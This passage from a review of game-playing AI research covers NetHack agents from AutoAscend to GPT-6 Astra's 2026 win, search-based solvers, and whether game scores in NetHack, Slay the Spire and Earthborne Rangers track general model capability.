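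The human games were almost useless with this method because the recordings show only the screen, not the keys pressed. The researchers trained a second network to guess the key pressed between one screen and the next, but they trained it on random play, which covers very little of the game. These results therefore do not show that human games are poor training data.

### Strategy labels, larger networks and practice

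In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) tried three ways to close the gap with AutoAscend. First, they modified the bot to record which strategy produced each key press, and collected about 110,000 games in a dataset called HiHack. One part of their network predicted the current strategy, and a separate part for each strategy chose the key. Second, they tried a larger network with a transformer, and third, they added reinforcement learning. They trained every network for 48 hours on one GPU.

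| Network | Mean score, imitation only | Mean score, imitation and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 658 | 1,204 |
| LSTM with strategy labels | 931 | 1,551 |
| Transformer and LSTM | 1,318 | 1,326 |
| Transformer and LSTM with strategy labels | 1,151 | 1,346 |

The strategy labels helped the LSTM, but simply enlarging the part of the network that chose the keys did not. The labels made the transformer worse when it was trained by imitation alone. Piterbarg and colleagues suggest that labels help a network that has not yet learned the recordings well but can harm one that already fits them too closely.

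AutoAscend averaged 8,556 in the same test. The best network averaged 1,551, closing about 11% of the gap between the basic LSTM and AutoAscend. None of the networks averaged deeper than dungeon level 1.4, perhaps because they died before AutoAscend would have started to descend.

More data and a larger network did not close the gap with AutoAscend either. A transformer with 98.9 million parameters did worse than one with 50.8 million, and the scores of networks trained by imitation levelled off at about 1,000 as the number of recorded games approached 100,000. Piterbarg and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not be enough.

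The limit of two days on one GPU probably made scale look less useful than it is. In *Dungeons and Data*, a network trained for 1.5 billion steps to imitate AutoAscend averaged 1,058 points as a human monk. Tuyls and colleagues later trained another network on 115 billion steps of AutoAscend's play, and it scored more than 5,000 with the same character.

### Forgetting during fine-tuning

Tuyls and colleagues' network was a good starting point for reinforcement learning, but ordinary fine-tuning made it worse. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) found that the network lost skills it needed later in the game.

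The imitating network rarely left the first level, so nearly all its new experience came from there. Changing its weights to improve play on that level can make it worse on deeper levels, because it uses the same weights throughout the game. Training cannot repair this damage until the network reaches the deeper levels again.

To prevent this, Wołczyk and colleagues used a method called kickstarting. They kept a frozen copy of the original policy, π\*, and penalised the new policy, π_θ, for moving away from it. The penalty is

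L = E[D_KL(π\*(s) ‖ π_θ(s))],

where the average runs over the situations s that the agent encounters, and D_KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose there are only two actions, and the original policy chose the first with a probability of 90%. If the new policy chooses it 80% of the time, the penalty is about 0.04, but if it does so only 10% of the time, the penalty is about 1.76. The agent can therefore make small improvements cheaply, but it needs a large gain in reward to justify abandoning an old habit.

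With kickstarting, the human monk's score rose from about 5,000 to more than 10,000, and the agent explored the dungeon more like AutoAscend did. A second version, which applied the penalty to situations from the original network's training data instead, also beat the original network, but by less.

Wołczyk and colleagues tested for forgetting directly by starting agents on level 4 or in Sokoban, at points AutoAscend had reached. On level 4, agents trained with either version of the penalty did consistently better than those trained without it. Sokoban contains items that could help the agent later, but solving it brings no immediate points, so ordinary training favoured other behaviour and the agent lost the skill.

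### Stating what knowledge an agent received

AutoAscend no longer leads. In 2023, *diff History for Neural Language Agents* put it ahead of every other agent, and BALROG's documentation still calls a hand-written bot the state of the art. GPT-6 Astra's win in September 2026 made that description out of date, but Kenny ran only three games with that model, too few to give a meaningful median to compare with AutoAscend's. The table lists these agents and the knowledge that people supplied to them.

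| Agent | Knowledge supplied | Characters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotHack, 2015 | Hand-written rules | Included a samurai and a knight | At least three wins, on an older version |
| SWAGGINZZZ, 2019 | Hand-written rules, the seed and human play at the start | Tourist | One win |
| AutoAscend, 2021 | Hand-written rules | Random | Median score of 5,300 |
| Piterbarg and colleagues' best network, 2023 | AutoAscend games with strategy labels | Random | Median score of 972 |
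| Wołczyk and colleagues' best network, 2024 | A network trained on AutoAscend games | Human monk | Mean score above 10,000 |
| Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces, 2026 | Five rewards chosen by people | Not comparable | Often reached the Oracle |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Written guides and the game's source code | Dwarven valkyrie | One win in three games |

AutoAscend learned nothing from play, yet it outscored all the trained agents in the Challenge. A high NetHack score is therefore not evidence of learning unless the researchers also report what knowledge they gave the agent. For example, Wołczyk and colleagues' agent may have got its habit of praying when hungry from AutoAscend's programmers. An agent trained from scratch would have to discover this habit itself, so the same score would be a much greater achievement. Even an agent described as "neural" may not have learned most of its skills,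 since RAPH won the neural track with mostly hand-written ones.

None of these hand-written bots won reliably. BotHack and SWAGGINZZZ depended on weaknesses that developers and server operators have since removed, and AutoAscend never came close to winning. The failure of hand-written rules to achieve ten wins in a row is a good reason to keep that as the benchmark's goal. The same reasoning does not justify comparisons at lower scores, where such rules have done very well.

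## Language-model agents in NetHack, up to the 2026 win

Language models are trained on text about NetHack, but in 2024 this helped them little. They died on the first few levels, and the hand-written bot AutoAscend did far better. In September 2026 a language model won the game.

### NetPlay

*Playing NetHack with LLMs* introduced NetPlay, the first agent to play NetHack using a language model with no training on the game. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not choose key presses. It picked from a list of ready-made skills such as "pickup", "kick" and "explore_level", and each skill's code worked out the keys. The agent repeated four steps:

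1. The software describes the current level in words. It lists the rooms and corridors, the objects in them and the number of steps to each, and it sorts monsters into close and distant ones.
2. It adds the list of skills and a short record of recent events, including the model's own earlier thoughts. This record holds at most 500 tokens, or a few hundred words.
3. The model writes down its reasoning and names one skill.
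4. The skill runs until it finishes or something important happens, such as a new monster coming into view. The software then returns to the first step.

Several parts of this design compensate for the model's weaknesses. It had trouble navigating levels, so the designers gave it AutoAscend's exploration routine as a single skill. It treated items anywhere on the map as within reach, so they wrote a version of the pickup command that first walks the hero to the item. It sometimes confused its own subgoals with the task of winning and declared the task finished, so they removed the skill for ending a task. GPT-3.5 and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 could not use the skills correctly at all.

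NetPlay played 20 full games as a valkyrie, the role with which most agents had done best in the NetHack Challenge. It stayed on the first few levels, and AutoAscend far outperformed it. NetPlay did better on small tests with detailed instructions. The model could often carry out someone else's plan, but when told to "win the game", it had to decide what mattered at each moment.

### BALROG

Paglieri and colleagues released BALROG in November 2024. Most tests of language-model agents at the time, such as office tasks and web browsing, took no more than a few dozen exchanges. Most of BALROG's six games are much longer, and all six generate new worlds or puzzles.

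| Game | What the agent does | Turns to finish | Time for a person to master |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Follows instructions such as "go to the blue ball" | About 10 | Seconds |
| TextWorld | Explores a house described in text and handles objects | About 100 | Minutes |
| Baba Is AI | Solves puzzles by pushing words that set the rules | About 100 | Hours |
| MiniHack | Solves five small NetHack tasks | About 100 | Hours |
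| Crafter | Gathers materials, makes tools and survives | About 1,000 | Hours |
| NetHack | Plays the full game | 10,000 to 100,000 | Years |

At the start of a game, the model receives the rules and a list of actions. It chooses one action at a time, with access to the last 16 observations. In NetHack, each observation includes a description in words and a map drawn in text symbols. If the model outputs an action that doesn't exist, the software reports the error and carries out a default action instead. Each game gives a score from 0 to 100, and a model's overall score is the average.

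Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored highest with text-only input, at about 32% each. Every model failed at the longer planning problems. In MiniHack, for example, none solved the box-pushing puzzles, where one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable.

NetHack was the hardest game. According to BALROG's documentation, OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, did best, with an average progression of 1.57% on the scale where a win counts as 100. That was almost three times the score of the next best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it still means that o1-preview's heroes died very early.

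Paglieri and colleagues also gave some models a picture of the game along with the text. Several played worse.

| Model | Average with text only (%) | Average with text and image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.6 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.3 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.0 | 25.8 |

The two columns cover slightly different games because TextWorld has no pictures. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0% on TextWorld after Google's filter flagged the game as unsafe. If all six games count equally, its text-only average over the other five was 25.2%, so images made almost no difference to its score. GPT-4o's loss of nearly ten points is more likely a real effect. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that models trained mostly on natural images handle grid-like game screens poorly, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet benefited from its training in operating a computer. In NetHack,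 images made no clear difference because the models scored close to zero with or without them.

### Knowing a rule and following it

Many of the deaths came from mistakes that the models could describe correctly. In NetHack, climbing the stairs out of level 1 takes the hero out of the dungeon and ends the game, and the models often did this shortly after starting. They answered correctly when Paglieri and colleagues asked them in a separate conversation what happens when a hero leaves. The models could also identify rotten food as potentially deadly, but they kept dying from it. Some died of overeating even though their instructions warned against it. Paglieri and colleagues call this the "knowing-doing gap".

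These failures probably have more than one cause. To avoid rotten meat, a player has to know when the animal died. A model that sees only 16 observations may have no record of a fight 50 moves earlier, so it can know that old corpses are dangerous without knowing how old a particular corpse is. AutoAscend avoids this problem by recording the age of every corpse. But missing information doesn't explain the overeating, nor does it explain why the models left the dungeon, since they could see the level number.

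Answering a direct question is also easier than playing, because someone who asks about leaving the dungeon has already picked out the relevant danger. A player has to think of it unprompted, at the right moment among thousands.

Mistakes also matter far less in a quiz than in a long game. Scores on an ordinary quiz couldn't distinguish between players who choose correctly 99%, 99.9% and 99.99% of the time. But suppose a situation comes up 1,000 times in a game and any wrong choice is fatal. The first player has almost no chance of surviving, the second has a 37% chance, and the third has a 90% chance.

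### Skills written as code

Newer models and better harnesses raised the BALROG scores. A harness is the software around a language model that gives it the state of the game, carries out its actions and keeps its notes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released about a year after BALROG, reached about 7% progression in a harness called BRAID, more than four times o1-preview's result. Both the model and the harness had changed, so the two results don't show which mattered more.

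*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* separates these effects by keeping the models fixed and changing only the actions they can choose. Its library, CodeHack, contains the 78 ready-made skills, short Python programs for tasks such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster. Each of 14 models played with key presses only, with skills only, and with both. In all three conditions, the same software tracked the map and inventory and handled some emergencies, so playing with skills did not also give a model better memory.

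| Average over 14 models | Key presses only | Both | Skills only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression (%) | 0.69 | 1.88 | 1.98 |
| Tokens per game (millions) | 6.7 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

Skills are cheaper because the model makes fewer decisions. One call to "explore" can produce dozens of key presses, which a program can work out with very little computation. On average, the models made about a fifth as many decisions per game with skills as with key presses.

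GPT-5 was the strongest of the 14. It entered the Gnomish Mines in 3% of its games with key presses and in 47% with skills. With skills, its success rate also rose from 28% to 97% on a small MiniHack task in which the hero has to find a wand and use it in a fight, and from zero to 25% on the hardest task, a quest that combines exploring, fighting and using items.

Much of GPT-5's trouble was therefore in turning a sensible decision into a long series of correct key presses. But the people who wrote the skills deserve some of the credit for the improvement, as they did with AutoAscend.

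No skill library covers everything in NetHack. In one game, GPT-5's hero was caught in a vault, a closed room full of gold, and a guard demanded that the hero drop the gold. CodeHack has no skill for this. After several useless calls, the agent switched to key presses, dropped the gold, walked out along the guard's corridor and went back to exploring with skills. When the researchers removed groups of skills from the library, performance generally fell less for agents that could also press keys than for those that could not.

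The researchers then used PPO to train two small models on the game's score. The table shows the results for Qwen-3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. In the last row, the model first learned to imitate 1,024 games played by a larger model.

| Training | Actions | Progression (%) | Deepest dungeon level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Key presses | 0.29 | 1.2 |
| PPO | Key presses | 1.94 | 1.5 |
| None | Skills | 1.49 | 2.5 |
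| PPO | Skills | 4.36 | 5.5 |
| Imitation, then PPO | Skills | 5.25 | 5.9 |

The agents with skills improved more for the same number of decisions, but each of their decisions covered more of the game, so they also had more experience to learn from. The best version went deeper than AutoAscend's average of level 3.1, but its mean score was about 1,000, compared with AutoAscend's median of 5,300.

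In these results, an agent that reached level 5.9 on average had a progression of 5.25%, so BRAID's 7% probably still corresponds to the early part of a dungeon with more than 50 levels. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (September 2026) concludes that agents using CodeHack do not come close to solving NetHack.

### GPT-6 Astra's win

That same month, GPT-6 Astra won. Kenny, a programmer who blogs about AI, had been trying to get language models through the game since at least January 2026, when Kenny built a harness by hand and tried several models in it. The models struggled. Kenny, who has never won NetHack, ended a January blog post wondering whether a person or a model would win first.

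The agent won a game of NetHack 3.6.7 on Hardfought, a public server, playing a dwarven valkyrie named CodexDelver. It came close on its first attempt and succeeded on its third, on 21 September, after 37,140 turns. Experts' winning games also take tens of thousands of turns, so this one was not unusually slow or cautious. The server's record of the game is public, and Kenny published all three runs.

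In January, Kenny had been convinced that a model would need a carefully handcrafted harness to win. This time, GPT-6 Astra wrote the harness itself. Kenny did not write a line of the code or even read it. The harness had four main parts:

- **Observations.** The agent read the game from a terminal, as a person would, with some added structure.
- **Actions.** It could send several actions at once without blindly holding down a key. This matters because a batch of twenty steps along a corridor is safe only if it stops when a monster appears.
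- **Helpers.** Small programs took care of the tedious parts of play.
- **Memory.** The agent kept its notes in files instead of relying on one enormous conversation.

Each part addresses a weakness of the earlier agents. NetPlay's memory held a few hundred words and the BALROG models saw 16 observations, so neither could have recalled where it had left an item thousands of turns earlier, but an agent with files can look it up. The helpers do the same job as CodeHack's skills, except that the model wrote them. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* had suggested that having models write their own skills might be a path to solving NetHack.

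Batches and helpers also keep the number of tokens in such a long game manageable. An agent that consulted its model on each of 37,140 turns, using 5,000 tokens each time, would process about 186 million tokens. This is almost 28 times the average for the key-press games above, which rarely got past the first level. The actual total depends mainly on how many turns each decision covers and how much text the model has to reread.

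The agent could consult outside information while it played, including NetHack's source code. The code contains the game's exact rules, such as how prayer and Medusa's gaze work.

Kenny considers NetHack a useful test because of the gap between knowing and doing. A model may explain a monster perfectly and then fail to use that knowledge when it meets one. To have at least a 50% chance of surviving 37,140 turns, a player has to keep the average risk of death no higher than about one in 54,000 per turn. GPT-6 Astra survived that long at least once. Its helper programs may have contributed, since a program can reliably check the hero's health before every step.

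It is hard to say how much of the success is due to the model. GPT-6 Astra is newer and stronger than any of the 14 models tested with CodeHack, but it also had the source code, its own programs and its notes. Two experiments would help separate the effects of the model from those of its tools: running an older model in the harness that GPT-6 Astra wrote, and having GPT-6 Astra play with key presses and no notes.

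### Antithesis: a search that can go back

Antithesis sells software that tests other companies' programs by running them many times with different inputs and looking for rare sequences that make them fail. Winning NetHack also requires a rare sequence of inputs, and the company's founders had the game in mind from the beginning. One of them proposed building a testing tool "so smart it can beat NetHack". Ryan started work on the problem in 2020.

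In November 2026, Ryan and colleagues reported that their software finds a way to win within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds, with a median time of less than two minutes on those seeds. They present their system as the first to win quickly and reliably with any character. They produced these figures themselves, and their comparison with earlier winners ignores an important difference in the rules. Their software can go back to an earlier point in a game, while GPT-6 Astra had one life per game.

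Suppose the hero meets a monster that it would beat one time in ten. A sensible player with one life runs away. The search can instead save the game state just before the fight and try 50 variations. For example, the hero might attack at once or wait a turn first, which changes the dice rolls that follow. The chance of winning at least one of the 50 fights is 99.5%. The search then continues from a win and discards the losses.

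In the path the search finally returns, the hero picks a nearly hopeless fight and wins. Picking such fights in a new dungeon would be fatal nine times out of ten. The best choice for a search can therefore be the opposite of the best choice for a player with one life.

Going back also lets the search gather information without risking the hero. It can have the hero drink an unknown potion to learn its effect, then return to the moment before. If the hero opens a door and finds a dragon, the search can go back and take the other corridor. A player with one life has to prepare for what might be behind the door, and much of the skill in NetHack is in that preparation.

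The search also needs guidance about which situations are promising. Ryan and colleagues describe their software as a tool for specifying part of a task and letting search fill in the rest, and say that AI agents use it particularly well. So their result also reflects a strategy that a person or a model supplied.

The Minecraft win by Faldor and colleagues' four agents falls between these two cases. The agents could not rewind the world, but an agent that died respawned there, and its teammates could recover the items it lost. Under NetHack's one-life rule, an agent's first death would have ended its game. The team entered the dragon's dimension after 13 hours and 33 minutes and needed nearly 14 more hours to win.

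### Which kind of "solved"

The table shows how far each result goes towards NLE's ten wins in a row with random characters.

| System | Result | What it establishes | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotHack, 2015 | At least three wins | Wins with more than one role | A record of how often it lost, and a method that works in newer versions |
| SWAGGINZZZ, 2019 | One win | The game's random numbers were predictable | A win without manipulating them, which NLE forbids |
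| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | One win in three games | A language model can get through the whole game with one life | Further wins, and wins with weaker characters |
| Antithesis, 2026 | Winning paths on nearly 80% of seeds | Most dungeons can be won quickly by a search that can go back | A player that wins without going back |

GPT-6 Astra's result is the only one of the four by a general-purpose model. It met some of NLE's conditions, because the agent played the complete game on a public server that did not let it reload after a mistake. But it played a dwarven valkyrie, one of the easiest characters. The series also ended with the first win, so the true win rate could be far below one in three. Even at that rate, GPT-6 Astra would win ten games in a row only about once in 59,000 tries.

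To have an even chance of passing NLE's test with games of this length, an agent would have to reduce its average risk of death to about one in 540,000 per turn, a tenth of the risk that would give it an even chance of winning a single game. No language-model agent appears to have taken the test by early December 2026.

Win rates are already available for Slay the Spire, a card game in which the player climbs a generated tower and, as in NetHack, starts again after dying. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the best models win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Months earlier, the best models could barely win at all. At a 20% win rate, the chance of winning ten games in a row is about one in ten million.

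A similar series in NetHack would be more informative than another single win. If researchers decided in advance to run 30 games, gave the agent random characters, and reported every loss, the measured win rate would usually be within about 10 percentage points of the agent's true win rate.

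## Whether game scores track general capability

A series of 30 games would show how well an agent plays NetHack. People often want a game score to show something broader, which is that AI systems are becoming more capable in general. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The game demands exploration, planning and memory.
2. No agent can win the game without these abilities.
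3. An agent that has them in the game also has them elsewhere.
4. A rising score therefore shows rising general capability.

The first two premises are fairly sound for winning a game, though not for partial progress. The third premise fails for programs that train on a single game. For general-purpose language models, the evidence for the third premise is better than it was in mid-2026 but still limited.

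### What the games demand

Designers built or chose these games because winning them seems to take exploration, planning and memory. Getting past Medusa in NetHack, for example, requires finding useful items, keeping them for thousands of turns and combining them correctly. In *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the research organisation Epoch AI gives similar reasons for testing models on a board game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised it. It also consists almost entirely of cards, so weak image recognition is not the main obstacle. One playthrough covers the first five days of the story, takes an experienced person two to four hours and offers 21 objectives.

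Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) shows how the game rewards planning. Players build a deck of 24 cards, and each point of harm, or "fatigue", removes a card. The day ends when the deck runs out, so losing a card means losing health, time and a possible move. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while a random player takes 3.5 and gets about five. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 and got fewer than eight. The models often went straight for an objective without first dealing with nearby creatures, which left them fewer rounds later in the day.

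Even a much simpler game may test something useful. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* argues that choosing the best move plausibly measures spatial reasoning and planning, though it grants that chess itself has little broader significance.

However, a game's demands depend on the information and tools the agent is given. An agent that can read NetHack's source code doesn't have to discover how Medusa's gaze works, and an agent that keeps notes in files has less to remember. Faults in NLE's interface made the game harder, and some agents failed because they lacked information rather than because they couldn't plan. Defenders of the premise can reply that notes and manuals only move work from the model to the software around it, and that the whole system still has to do everything the game requires. This is a good reply, but the score then measures the whole system rather than the model alone. The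 reply also applies only to winning, since early progress in NetHack demands much less.

### A specialist that wins

The card game Slay the Spire has 20 levels of added difficulty, called Ascensions, and an optional last opponent called the Heart. By December 2026, a program named Amber Eye had won 90 of 100 games at Ascension 20 with the Heart included, always playing as the same character, the Ironclad. In *Amber Eye*, its developer, 8e9f, describes training it from scratch on one desktop computer for about a month.

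Amber Eye uses the methods of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. A neural network estimates how good a position is and which moves look promising. A search uses these estimates to try many continuations in a simulator. The network trains on the results of the games it plays, which improves its estimates and makes later searches more effective. It started with almost no knowledge of how the game works and learned from about 13.8 million games. At an hour per game, a person playing nonstop would need almost 1,600 years to play that many.

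In the 100 test games, Amber Eye searched 262,000 positions per move, which took 30 to 60 minutes per game. It did not know the seed or the state of the random number generator, so unlike Antithesis's NetHack search, it could not keep only the lines of play with lucky random outcomes. The results imply a true win rate between about 83% and 94%, and its longest streak was 19 wins. The NLE criterion requires this kind of reliability in NetHack, but with random characters.

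Another program like Amber Eye, AlphaDefect, wins 80% of its games at Ascension 10 of *Slay the Spire 2*. Kaneko (2026) interviews a researcher behind it in *『Slay the Spire 2』のアセンション10に“80％勝てるAI”は「石の加湿器」が大好きで、絶対に捨てゲーしない鬼メンタル*.

These programs search ahead, which is a form of planning, so they are consistent with the claim that winning takes planning. Amber Eye also explored the game widely during training. But it can plan and explore only in Slay the Spire, and cannot play NetHack or answer a question. A win is therefore evidence of general capability only if one also knows what kind of program won.

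### General-purpose models at the same game

Language models win much less often at high difficulty. Chen reported win rates of up to 20% at the hardest setting, a figure from Epoch AI's SpireClimb benchmark. Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October 2026 that the models' improvement at the easiest setting had taken only six months.

Amber Eye's 90% and the models' 20% are not directly comparable. Chen's article covers both Slay the Spire and its sequel, while Amber Eye played only the original, and only as the Ironclad. "Hardest setting" can also mean different things, since a run that stops before the Heart is easier to win than one that includes it. Even under identical rules, Amber Eye would have had the advantage of millions of practice games and a simulator for testing moves. The objection to the argument does not depend on the size of this gap, only on the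 fact that a program that can do nothing else wins most of its games at the highest difficulty.

How the models lose may be more informative than how often. Fujiwara (2026), in *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究*, reports on a study in which models including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 played *Slay the Spire* at the highest difficulty. They struggled particularly in the second half of a game, and died because they had put safety first too often. A player who avoids hard fights early also misses the rewards that make later fights winnable. Amber Eye's training should discourage this habit, because the network learns from whether it won the whole game.

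### Winning with one card

A general-purpose model can also do well by avoiding what the designers wanted to test. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it did far better than earlier models at Earthborne Rangers because it had found how to exploit a card that bypasses much of the game's fatigue and travel. Epoch AI banned the card in September 2026 because it did not want to measure whether a model could find "one weird trick".

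Finding the trick still took skill. Earlier models had played the card without exploiting it fully, and the best human player in Epoch AI's tests used it too. In follow-up tests, several other strong models scored about the same with and without the card. Astra's jump in score was evidence that it could discover a strong strategy, but not that it could manage fatigue, one of the skills Epoch AI had meant to test.

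### Whether the score belongs to the model

*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's result depends on the format of its observations. GPT-5.6 Sol played full Craftax with the same memory software and reasoning effort, and only the observation format changed. The results are averages over five games.

| What the model received | Return (% of 226) | Points |
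|---|---|---|
| A grid of symbols with a legend | 11.4 | 26 |
| An image | 3.7 | 8 |
| Craftax's own text description | 0.3 | Less than 1 |

The grid probably helped because it shows which things are next to each other, so the model doesn't have to rebuild a map from a list of coordinates. Anyone who tested the model only with Craftax's own text would have concluded that it could hardly play.

Results also depended on the software around the model. With a basic harness, which showed the model only the instructions and the game history, Sol's results levelled off near 11% however much it reasoned. With a second harness, which kept a short record of plans and landmarks and gave advice about the current floor, the result rose to 15.8% at the highest reasoning effort.

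Even a technical setting can change a score considerably. In Earthborne Rangers, once the record of play exceeds a set length, the software replaces it with a summary. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with this limit at 250,000 tokens than with it near the model's maximum, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Each difference is worth between two and three of the 21 objectives. Using one setting for all models would have favoured one of these two, so Epoch AI at first tested every model with both settings and reported the better result.

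Two Minecraft runs from 2026 show how hard it can be to credit a result to a model. In October, the team of four Gemini 4 Argon agents beat the game on the Easy setting. A month earlier, GPT-6 Astra had played for 141 hours in a test by the evaluation company Vals AI without finishing the game. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, Astra had got further than any AI system before it. Then a creeper, a monster that explodes, destroyed the chest where Astra had put its most valuable items and the bed where its character returned after dying. Astra later spent several hours growing potatoes.

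These results do not show that Gemini 4 Argon is the better player, because the conditions differed in several ways:

- **Controls.** The Gemini agents wrote programs using the Mineflayer library, which gives a program the positions of nearby blocks and creatures and carries out its commands. Astra reportedly used ordinary computer controls, which would have left it to find its way from the screen.
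- **Playing time.** Four agents playing for 27 hours have about 109 hours of play between them, which is not far short of Astra's 141.
- **Risk.** One explosion could ruin Astra's whole game, but a team of four with separate equipment would probably have lost much less.

In October, Mantell and Stewart put Astra slightly above Gemini 4 Argon on Epoch AI's general index of model capability. So the team's better result probably came more from its tools and its numbers than from its model. Running each model in the other's setup would test this.

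A score can still be useful for comparing models in a fixed harness. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra play one game of Craftax with the better harness at maximum effort. It earned 51.4% of the maximum return, while Sol averaged 15.8% with the same harness. One game is little evidence, but the difference is large.

### Game scores and general indices

If abilities in a game carry over to other tasks, models that do well at the game should also do well elsewhere. We can check this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice results so that random guessing counts as zero and corrects for benchmarks with known errors. It then takes each model's best result on each benchmark and leaves out models with fewer than four results.

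Epoch AI plots Earthborne Rangers scores against this index, with a trend line showing the score the index predicts. Models above the line play better than their general capability implies, and models below it play worse. The farther models fall from the line, the less well the index predicts their game scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra at 166 on the index, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. By late October, Fable 5.1's figure had risen to 166. Although Astra's initial lead on the index was only two points, it brought a huge jump in board game scores, largely because of one card.

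Even a close correlation between game scores and performance on other tasks would be weaker evidence than it looks, because newer models are better at almost everything. If models get better at both Spanish and chess every year, their scores in the two will correlate strongly, even though knowing Spanish does not help with chess. A better test would compare models released at about the same time and check whether those with higher game scores also do better at other tasks.

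Results across many games are more convincing than one correlation. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested two models from the Qwen family on 303 small games, with 25 seeds per game. The larger and newer model did better on 270 of them and needed an average of 24 turns per game, compared with 73 for the smaller one. This consistent lead suggests a general difference between the models, because the larger one is unlikely to have had special training in most of these games. But the test covered only games, so it doesn't show whether the lead extends to other kinds of work.

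The index is also an imperfect measure of useful capability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the organisation's standard for its employees. A game score could therefore track the index perfectly and still not predict whether a model can do a job.

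### Learning from practice

Epoch AI is mainly interested in whether models get better at Earthborne Rangers with practice, as a stand-in for learning a new job. Measuring this improvement also helps explain a rising score, which can come from a higher starting level or from faster learning.

In experiments published on 1 July 2026, Epoch AI had models play 10 or 30 times in a row. The models could take notes throughout and knew that only the last fifth of the playthroughs would count. Their scores stayed roughly flat. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did better than models from a year earlier, but only because they started at a higher level.

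The models also experimented very little. Players can choose among 32 basic types of deck, and may complete twice as many objectives with the strongest as with the weakest. Yet each model used one type in at least half of its practice games, and some used nothing else. A guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, leaving the models well below the expert's 20, though a more detailed guide later helped more. The models thus had trouble both discovering good strategies and carrying out those discovered by others.

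Epoch AI later introduced a clearer measure of learning. A model plays eight practice games and then two scored games, and its result is the number of objectives it reaches in the better scored game. In a separate test, it plays only the two scored games. Its learning score is the first result minus the second. In July, learning scores were indistinguishable from zero, or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models had gained two or three.

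The July conclusion is now out of date. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The comparison may understate the models' learning relative to people's, because Epoch AI measures human learning differently, by comparing people's final games with their first two. Players knew the first two would not count, so they may not have tried as hard for points, which would exaggerate their improvement. However, Epoch AI saw no sign that players had taken their early games less seriously.

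Fable 5.2 also set a record of 174 on the general index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), as one would expect if learning in a game reflects a general ability. But index scores had already risen for a year among the earlier models, which did not learn from practice, so the index does not depend much on that ability.

### Training on games and testing elsewhere

An experiment can provide stronger evidence than a correlation. If researchers train a model on games and it improves at something else, it must have learned something from the games that carries over.

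Creus Castanyer and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model with about 4 billion parameters, on 100 short games for a total of 102,400 episodes. Its average return in new instances of the same games rose from 0.012 to 0.319 on a scale from −1 to 1. For comparison, they trained two other copies the same way, one on 100 maths problems and the other on 100 programming problems.

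They then tested all the copies on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles whose answers a program can check. The problems covered 31 tasks, and each model had three attempts at every problem.

| Training | Correct answers (%) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.04 | |
| 100 programming problems | 58.98 | 2.94 |
| 100 maths problems | 62.29 | 6.25 |
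| 100 games | 63.48 | 7.44 |

The gain of 7.44 points is good evidence that training on games can improve performance on other tasks, since the test problems required a direct answer rather than a series of moves. But training on maths produced most of the same gain. The advantage of games over maths was only 1.19 points, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 2.02. That interval accounts for chance in which problems were in the test, but not for differences between training runs. The comparison used one trained model per subject, so a second run could easily change the order.

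The test was also fairly similar to the training, since Reasoning Gym consists of puzzles and includes a games category. The changes were inconclusive on MathArena, which uses math competition problems, and on SWE-bench, which uses real programming tasks. The training games lasted at most 512 steps, so the experiment did not test whether practice at very long games such as NetHack helps with long projects outside games.

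Two earlier studies had similar results. Lanxiang Hu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on the puzzle games Sokoban or Tetris improved a model's results on other games, planning problems and a simulated online shop. Yunfei Xie and colleagues trained a model on visual arcade games, and it got better at questions that combine text and images, including mathematical ones. These experiments show that some skills carry over from games, but the models already had broad knowledge from their training text, which Amber Eye's network lacked.

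### What else can raise a score

General-purpose models have improved rapidly at Slay the Spire, and the general index has risen as well. This is the best recent evidence that rising game scores track rising capability. A change this large in a complicated game surely reflects some broader improvement.

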